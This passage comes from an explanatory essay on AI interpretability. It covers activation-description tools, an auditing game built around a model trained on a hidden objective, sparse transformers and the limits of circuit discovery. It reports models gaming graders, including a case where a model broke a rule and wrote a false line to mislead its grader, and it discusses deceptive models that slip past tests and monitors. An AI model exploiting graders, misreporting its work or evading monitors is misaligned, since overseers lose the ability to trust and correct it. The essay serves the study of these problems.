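where h̄ is the average list of activations. A reconstructor that always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The trained systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so 20–40% of the variation is missing from the descriptions.

This reward doesn't require the description to make sense to a person, just as a reward for right answers doesn't require a readable chain of thought. In some early runs the text degenerated into gibberish while the score rose. The researchers prevented this by first training both networks on summaries written by another Claude model, which had read the original texts and guessed what a language model would be representing where each one broke off. They also penalised the verbalizer for drifting from that style. To check for a hidden code, they paraphrased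 the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The reconstructor did almost as well with the altered versions, so it was probably relying on the meaning. The quality of the writing still declined steadily during training.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions contained false claims about the text at a substantial rate, which training did not reduce. For a passage on Korean history, the verbalizer named a royal chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Broad themes were right more often than names or quotations, and a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens. On a classification test with known answers, people could have relied on the Opus 4.6 descriptions 86% of the time, compared with 83% early in training. All these checks concern things that people can look up, which isn't possible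 for claims about what the model suspects. Those claims may be more or less reliable.

Researchers can check the descriptions indirectly. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions showed the model treating the user as a Russian speaker well before it replied and, in the researchers' example, before the user had mentioned vodka. The researchers guessed that somebody had translated the questions in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language. They then found such examples in the training data, which is strong evidence that the descriptions were about something real.

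Researchers can also edit a description and test whether the model's behaviour changes to match. In a rhyming couplet about a carrot, Opus 4.6 had apparently planned to end on "rabbit" before it began the second line. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, used the reconstructor to convert both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The new rhyme appeared about half the time, though the line was sometimes garbled.

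Sentences can describe a concept that has no name more easily than single words can, because they can combine familiar ideas to explain an unfamiliar one. But a model may be unable to describe some of what its activations contain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model trained to misbehave when its input contains a secret trigger. The model may be unable to state the trigger even though other tools can detect it. Similarly, a model might be unable to describe a truly foreign concept that other tools can detect, and that concept might make up part of the variation that the descriptions leave out.

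### Searching for a hidden objective

To test whether such tools can uncover a motive, researchers need a model whose motive they already know. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic created one. They first trained a language model on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by the models that grade AI systems. According to the documents, for example, these graders gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on most of these biases and to conceal why.

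Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had access to the model's weights and training data, and they worked out the hidden objective. The fourth could only talk to the model, and it failed. Sparse autoencoders helped, but possibly because they led investigators to the invented documents that revealed the objective. In later work, AI agents investigated the model. They succeeded with an autoencoder trained on the same data as the model and failed with one whose training text left out those documents. A developer looking for an unknown motive might have no such documents to find.

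Fraser-Taliente and colleagues set a similar task for AI agents, using tools trained only on general text. An agent succeeded if it discovered that the model had learned that its odd habits exploited known errors in graders. Agents that could read natural language descriptions of the model's activations sometimes managed this without access to the training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They had a feature for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected the chocolate with the medical advice.

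The verbalizer began as a copy of the model under investigation, so it had also indirectly learned about the Oxford study, which gave its descriptions an advantage that the experiment doesn't remove. Descriptions from about halfway through the network mentioned biased graders, while those from two-thirds of the way through mentioned individual biases but not the idea behind them. An investigator who didn't know the answer could easily have chosen the wrong layer. When the agents could search only the pretraining text, a plain search worked so well that the descriptions didn't help.

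This hidden objective was also unusually easy to put into words, because the model had learned it from documents that described it. The CoinRun agent, by contrast, learned to run right from experience alone. A language model could also pick up habits in RL that nothing it has read describes. The experiment shows that investigators can recover a motive the model has words for. This is encouraging for detecting reward-seeking, since language models have read a good deal about graders.

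### A monitor for thoughts about the grader

Højmark and colleagues measured reward-seeking by changing what a model believed and watching its behaviour. Natural language descriptions of a model's activations might reveal thoughts about the grader more directly. In one training transcript, Claude Mythos Preview had to write a program without using macros, which are stored sequences of commands. It used one anyway and added a line to the program saying it hadn't. The model's written output didn't mention a grader, but according to the descriptions of its activations, the false line was meant to mislead one.

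The team also tried a version of the test in which o3 had answered 4. They asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number but told it in the prompt that even numbers would earn a reward. It nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the reward appeared in the descriptions. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and made the corresponding change to the activations, the model gave odd numbers more often. A random change of the same kind had less effect. The edit didn't add the word "odd", so it seems to have altered what the model believed about the reward. But the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and it apparently doesn't occur in the publicly available version of the model.

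Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports a wider search. The company sampled tens of thousands of attempts from across the model's reinforcement learning and used a verbalizer to describe the activations at 50 random tokens in each. Another Claude model judged whether each description reflected reasoning about a grader. In about 5% of the attempts, the second model found such reasoning even though neither the prompt nor the first model's written output mentioned grading. In 0.5% of all the attempts, including those whose prompts did mention grading, the first model appeared to adapt its behaviour to exploit the grader.

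Anthropic calls these results preliminary and does not trust the pipeline to give precise rates. A little arithmetic shows why. Suppose one flagged description is enough to count an attempt, as in the similar test that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used for awareness of being tested. If one description in 1,000 is a false alarm, the share of attempts with at least one is

$$1 - 0.999^{50} \approx 4.9\%.$$

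A very low error rate could therefore produce the whole result. Sampling could also miss real cases. If the model thinks about the grader at 1% of its tokens, a random sample of 50 will include none of them about 60% of the time. Reading every token would avoid this, but each description can take 500 tokens to write, so covering a whole training run would take far too much compute.

Anthropic says other early experiments give it some confidence that the verbalizer isn't inventing these thoughts. A useful comparison would be to run the same pipeline on ordinary conversations that nobody was going to grade. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made a similar comparison when they checked whether models were aware of being tested. They flagged only 2 of 50 everyday coding sessions, and both were about designing tests. The share flagged was above 5% on 10 of 16 sets of real tests, and on 7 of those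 10 the models never wrote that they suspected a test.

Even an accurate monitor would show only that a model was thinking about the grader, not that the thought changed its behaviour. Anthropic has some evidence that a model's belief that it is being tested affects what it does. The company weakened directions associated with this belief in Opus 4.8 and ran the model through 200 scenarios designed to reveal bad behaviour. The model deceived people more often and cooperated more readily with misuse. Weakening unrelated directions had a similar but smaller effect, and the changes also made the model's writing worse, so damage to the model may account for part of the increase. Running the same experiment on thoughts about the grader during RL would test reward-seeking more directly.

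These methods would not transfer easily to a system that had learned only by solving problems. A copy of AlphaZero can't write descriptions of its activations, and AlphaZero has no vocabulary for the Jacobian lens to use. Somebody could train one language model to describe AlphaZero's activations and another to rebuild them from the descriptions. But this method produced readable text only after the networks had been trained on summaries of what the activations probably contained. For chess, the summaries could come from human commentary, so the descriptions would start out in human terms. If the activations contained something that no commentator had noticed, the two networks would have to develop their own way of expressing it, and their reward would not depend on whether anyone else could understand it.

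## Whether an explanation short enough to understand must exist

If two networks invented their own way of describing AlphaZero's activations, people could try to translate the descriptions into ordinary language. They might fail because no explanation is both accurate and short enough to understand. Even if one exists, it might take too long to find, or they might find several that pass the same tests but contradict one another.

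### Decisions with too many causes

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that advanced AI systems will make some decisions that nobody can explain in a way that is both understandable and completely accurate. His example is a neural network that approves or refuses mortgages using 100 facts about each applicant. An explanation that included every fact and every weight would be a copy of the network. One that mentioned only the two most important facts would be easy to follow but inaccurate, because the other 98 contributed too.

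He supports this with a counting argument about data compression. There are 2^N strings of N bits, but the number of shorter strings is only

$$1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 2^{N-1} = 2^N - 1,$$

so no method can shorten every string without losing information. If we encode each possible decision as a string, together with the data and model behind it, some decisions will have no shorter description.

The argument shows that some strings can't be compressed, but not that a trained network is one of them. The network that adds modulo 113 has about 230,000 weights, yet a page of trigonometry explains nearly everything it does. A short description can also fail to explain a network. AlphaZero's training program, the rules of chess and its random seed might fit in a short book, and in principle a computer could use them to reproduce the finished network exactly. But we wouldn't learn from reading the book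 why AlphaZero sacrifices a bishop.

There is some evidence that explanations can become unmanageably long in practice. In 2026, Anthropic's interpretability researchers reported in Transformer Circuits Thread that they had tried to rewrite a transformer as features and the connections between them. The rewritten version had more helpful connections than the original had parameters. The researchers suspect that a better choice of features would shorten it.

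Even when a system can't be described completely, particular questions about it can be answered accurately. Suppose the mortgage network gives an applicant a score of −1.5, where a score above 0 means approval, and gives her +0.5 when the bank reruns it with half her debt. "It would have approved you with half the debt" is short and accurate, although it leaves out 99 of the facts. It also answers the question she is most likely to ask. Similarly, a developer may need to know only whether a model's answer depended on a belief about the grader.

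Questions about every possible case are much harder to answer than questions about one. The bank can find out whether the applicant's postcode affected her result by changing it and running the network again. To find out whether a postcode ever matters, the bank could run the same test on every possible applicant. But if each of the 100 facts is a yes or no, there are about 10^30 possible applicants, and checking a billion a second would take about 40 trillion years. Somebody might prove the answer from the weights instead, but there may be no short proof.

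Yampolskiy also treats the ideal explanation as a proof that the decision was right, such as a line of play that forces checkmate in 12 moves. The logician Kurt Gödel showed that some true mathematical statements have no proof, and Yampolskiy infers that some decisions have no explanation. But why a program chose a move is a different question from whether the move is best. It chose the move by a finite calculation, so a complete record of its reasons exists. That record may be far too long for anyone to read, which is the better argument for his conclusion.

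### The cost of finding the smallest circuit

Researchers often look for a circuit, a part of the network that is enough to produce some behaviour. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied how hard such searches are. In one version, somebody supplies a network M, an input x and a size limit u, and asks for a circuit C such that

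$$|C| \le u \quad \text{and} \quad C(x) = M(x).$$

The circuit has at most u neurons and gives the same answer as the whole network. A computer can try every subset of a 20-neuron network, since there are only about a million, but a 300-neuron network has more subsets than there are atoms in the observable universe.

Adolfi and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-complete, which means a computer can quickly check a proposed circuit, but nobody knows a method that quickly finds one in every large network. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists. The problem remains hard even if the network has only a few layers, or if the circuit only has to be close to the smallest, under any of the five definitions of "close" that they tried. Finding a circuit that matches the network on every possible input is harder still, because even checking a candidate can require an enormous search.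 They think this difficulty partly explains why circuits that work on researchers' examples often fail on others.

These worst-case results count against a method that is fast on every network, including networks designed to be difficult. Trained networks may be easier. The single-input version can also be translated into satisfiability, a standard logic problem that existing programs often solve well in practice. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks could have a helpful structure, but think the evidence so far is against it.

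Researchers can also set an easier goal: finding a circuit that gives the right answer and one neuron that circuit can't do without. They could list 1,000 neurons and delete the first half. If the answer stays the same, they delete more, and if it changes, they restore some. Provided that deleting all the neurons changes the answer, about ten tests will identify a neuron whose removal from the remaining circuit changes it. The circuit may still contain hundreds of useless neurons, but the researchers have a place to intervene.

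A computer can also easily find neurons that respond strongly to every example of a concept and weakly to every counterexample, by checking neurons one at a time. Adolfi and colleagues conclude that hardness "should not paralyze efforts" to interpret networks. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) continues work on the more tractable questions, covering automatic circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

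The proofs cover multi-layer perceptrons, a simple type of network that also forms part of every transformer. They don't depend on a network's training data, so they hold whether or not it learned from human text.

### Several explanations of one network

Consider a four-neuron network that should answer yes when exactly one of two inputs, a and b, is on. It answers yes if the neurons' combined effect is above zero.

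| Neuron | Active when | Effect on the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a or b is on, or both | +1 |
| 2 | both are on | −1 |
| 3 | only a is on | +1 |
| 4 | only b is on | +1 |

Neurons 1 and 2 alone give the right answer for every input, by the rule "at least one, but not both". So do neurons 3 and 4, by the rule "a without b, or b without a". Six of the 16 possible subsets of neurons give the right answer for every input, but only these two pairs need every neuron they contain. The two pairs share no neurons.

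Deleting neuron 2 from the full network makes it wrongly answer yes when both inputs are on, because nothing then cancels neuron 1. A researcher who found neurons 3 and 4 first might still conclude that neuron 2 was irrelevant. The circuit they found would accurately describe what neurons 3 and 4 can do by themselves, but it would be misleading about the full network.

One neuron can also have two interpretations. Neuron 2 computes "and" if being on means "true". If being off means "true", it computes "or", because it is off whenever at least one input is off.

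In 2025, researchers tested how common this is in trained networks small enough for a computer to list every candidate explanation. For a network that had learned the function in the table, they found dozens of circuits that reproduced it perfectly, and on average several hundred ways to read each circuit as a set of logic gates. Searching the network for a proposed algorithm didn't give a unique answer either. These networks learned from correct answers to logic problems, without human text or reward.

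Some of these explanations differ only in notation, like the choice between "and" and "or", or in detail, as with the Clock and the Pizza. Others predict different results when somebody changes the network, and experiments like deleting neuron 2 can distinguish between them. But nobody can try every change and input on a large model. Two accounts of its motives could make the same predictions for every test so far and different predictions for what it would do if it believed nobody was watching.

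Any explanation that works is enough for predicting or steering a network on familiar inputs, but not for finding out whether the network is deceptive.

### How reliable interpretability needs to be

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is the best-known optimist. In *The urgency of interpretability* (2025), he argues that people can't reliably predict or prevent harmful behaviour in systems whose decisions they don't understand. He thinks progress on features and circuits could lead to something like an MRI scan for AI, but worries that AI capabilities are advancing faster. *Anthropic CEO wants to open the black box of AI models by 2027* (Ben's Bites) reports that he set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most problems in AI models by 2027.

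A month later, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that years of trying to explain AI systems through their internal mechanisms had failed to give insight into their behaviour. They blame a flawed assumption, roughly that something so complex must have mechanisms simple enough for people to grasp. They are right that nothing guarantees this, but "failed" is too strong, since researchers had already worked out the addition network and traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds. They also cite Google DeepMind's decision to give sparse autoencoders a lower priority, but that was a judgement about only one tool.

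Neel Nanda, who led the work on the addition network and now leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, takes a position between the two in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). He doesn't expect current research to produce highly reliable ways of checking whether a superintelligent system is safe, by interpretability or any other means. Interpretability tools make errors, and researchers usually have no correct answer to check the results against. Finding one deceptive computation is also much easier than showing that there are none. But a sufficiently intelligent system could get around tests of its behaviour too, so Nanda recommends using both interpretability and behavioural tests.

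Combining methods helps most when they fail for different reasons. If three tests each miss 20% of deceptive models and their failures are independent, only 0.8% of those models will get past all three. But if all three test behaviour, and deceptive models pass by behaving well whenever they detect signs of a test, all three may miss the same 20%. A mediocre probe could then help more than another good behavioural test, as long as detecting those signs doesn't also change what the probe measures.

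Nanda (2025) explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that his team moved away from reverse-engineering because it wanted results it could check on current models. The interviewer Robert Wiblin summarises Nanda's view as "probably dead" for the most ambitious version of the field. Nanda still opposes large cuts to the research. In remarks quoted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, he says he no longer expects interpretability to guarantee that a system isn't deceptive, and he doesn't expect anything else to either.

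Amodei and Nanda disagree less than the titles of their essays suggest. A tool that caught 90% of problems would meet Amodei's goal of detecting most of them, but it would be far less reliable than the standard Nanda thinks is unachievable. The evidence from 2026 fits Nanda's position better. A tool that describes activations in words led researchers to faulty training data, but Anthropic doesn't trust the same kind of tool to measure how often Claude Opus 4.8 thought about its grader.

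### Training networks to have fewer connections

Developers could try to avoid the problem by training networks that are easier to understand. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* by forcing most of a network's weights to be zero. In an ordinary, dense network, nearly every neuron connects to many others. A network with few connections is less able to spread one concept over many neurons.

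After each training step, the researchers keep only a limited number of weights in each part of the network, those furthest from zero, and set the rest to zero. If four weights are 0.9, −0.4, 0.1 and −0.02 and the limit is two, they become 0.9, −0.4, 0 and 0. A later step can bring a weight back if it changes that weight enough. The limit starts high enough to keep every weight, and the researchers gradually lower it during training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is not zero.

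The models learned to predict Python code. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a piece of text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit whose performance was equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. They replaced the activations outside the circuit with their average values. The circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well.

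The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron detects that a quotation mark has opened, and another records which kind it was. The model then looks up the opening mark's kind and copies it. Deleting the circuit severely damages performance on the task, so the circuit is necessary as well as sufficient.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. Two opening brackets in ten tokens average 0.2, which is above the threshold, but two in 40 tokens average only 0.05. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would close long nested lists wrongly, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. This is a good sign of understanding, because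 the researchers used the explanation to predict a failure that nobody had looked for.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train as dense models of similar ability. If a dense model takes one day to train, a similarly able sparse model would take between three months and almost three years on the same machines. For a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits simpler but the model worse at predicting code. Making the whole model larger improves this trade-off, and OpenAI says in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* that this suggests larger models could be both capable and interpretable. But Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they say it won't be feasible to train a leading model this way.

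They propose using sparse models to study dense ones instead. In a preliminary experiment, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with small networks translating between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's record of which opening quotation mark had appeared, and translated that change into the dense model's activations, the dense model also became much more likely to use the other mark. A similar test with colons had a weaker effect. They suggest using this method to study narrow but important kinds of behaviour, such as deception or pursuing goals.

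When Gao announced the work on a forum (leogao, 2025), Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, asked how it could scale to the circuits for a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve far more than a few neurons. Gao and colleagues had chosen three circuits because they looked simple, and had spent about a day on each.

*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (February 2026) replicates the main results but presents evidence that the small circuits don't reflect how the models compute their answers. As the network with four neurons shows, a search for a small circuit that works may find one that plays a different role in the whole network. More encouragingly, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, which isn't true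 of dense models. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) tries to avoid the need for sparse training by extracting circuits from ordinary dense models.

All the sparse models in OpenAI's experiments learned from code that people wrote. The sparsity constraint doesn't depend on the source of the loss, so somebody could also apply it to a chess program that learns by self-play. The constraint limits the number of connections but doesn't favour human concepts, so the program might have simple circuits built from ideas that no chess player recognises. Sparsity would still help, because a person can study an unfamiliar idea more easily when it occupies only a few neurons.

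### Explanations from another AI

Gao and colleagues expect that circuits for complex behaviour would be extremely large, and that people might need automated tools to understand them. Such a tool would probably be another AI. Yampolskiy thinks this doesn't solve the problem, because the second system could also give only an inaccurate summary or a copy of the first network that only it can use. He adds that an advanced AI could tailor a convincing lie to each listener.

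He is too pessimistic about explanations that are hard to find but easy to check. If a machine factors 8,633 into 89 times 97, anyone can multiply the numbers to check the result without trusting the machine. The smallest-circuit problem has this property when it concerns one input. An AI could search for the circuit, and people could run it on that input to check its answer.

A claim that a model will never deceive its users is different, because it covers every possible input. A second AI could look for a counterexample, and people could check any it found. If it found none, they would have to decide whether it had searched well and reported honestly. One commenter on *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* worries that even a detector right 99.999% of the time would lead people to delegate oversight in ways that could go wrong.

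Spot checks don't remove the need for trust either. Suppose an AI makes 10,000 claims about a model, three of them false, and people check 100 at random. They have only about a 3% chance of checking any of the false ones. Three errors in 10,000 may be acceptable if they are accidents, but a dishonest AI would make sure the false claims were the ones that mattered.

The explainer's training also matters. If people reward explanations they find convincing, the explainer may learn to tell them what they already believe, like the human simulator in the vault example. Developers could instead reward explanations that help someone predict what the model will do in a new case. This encourages empty persuasion less, but only in cases where somebody can observe the result.

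Correct answers from a reliable explainer would be useful, but they wouldn't always amount to understanding. An AI might report that a model closes nested lists wrongly once they exceed 40 tokens, and a programmer could confirm it. She still wouldn't know what to expect if someone put a stray opening bracket in a comment before the list. If the AI had told her that the model averages opening brackets, she could work out that the stray bracket would raise the average and might make the model close a simple list with two brackets. Gao and colleagues tried this, and the model made that mistake.
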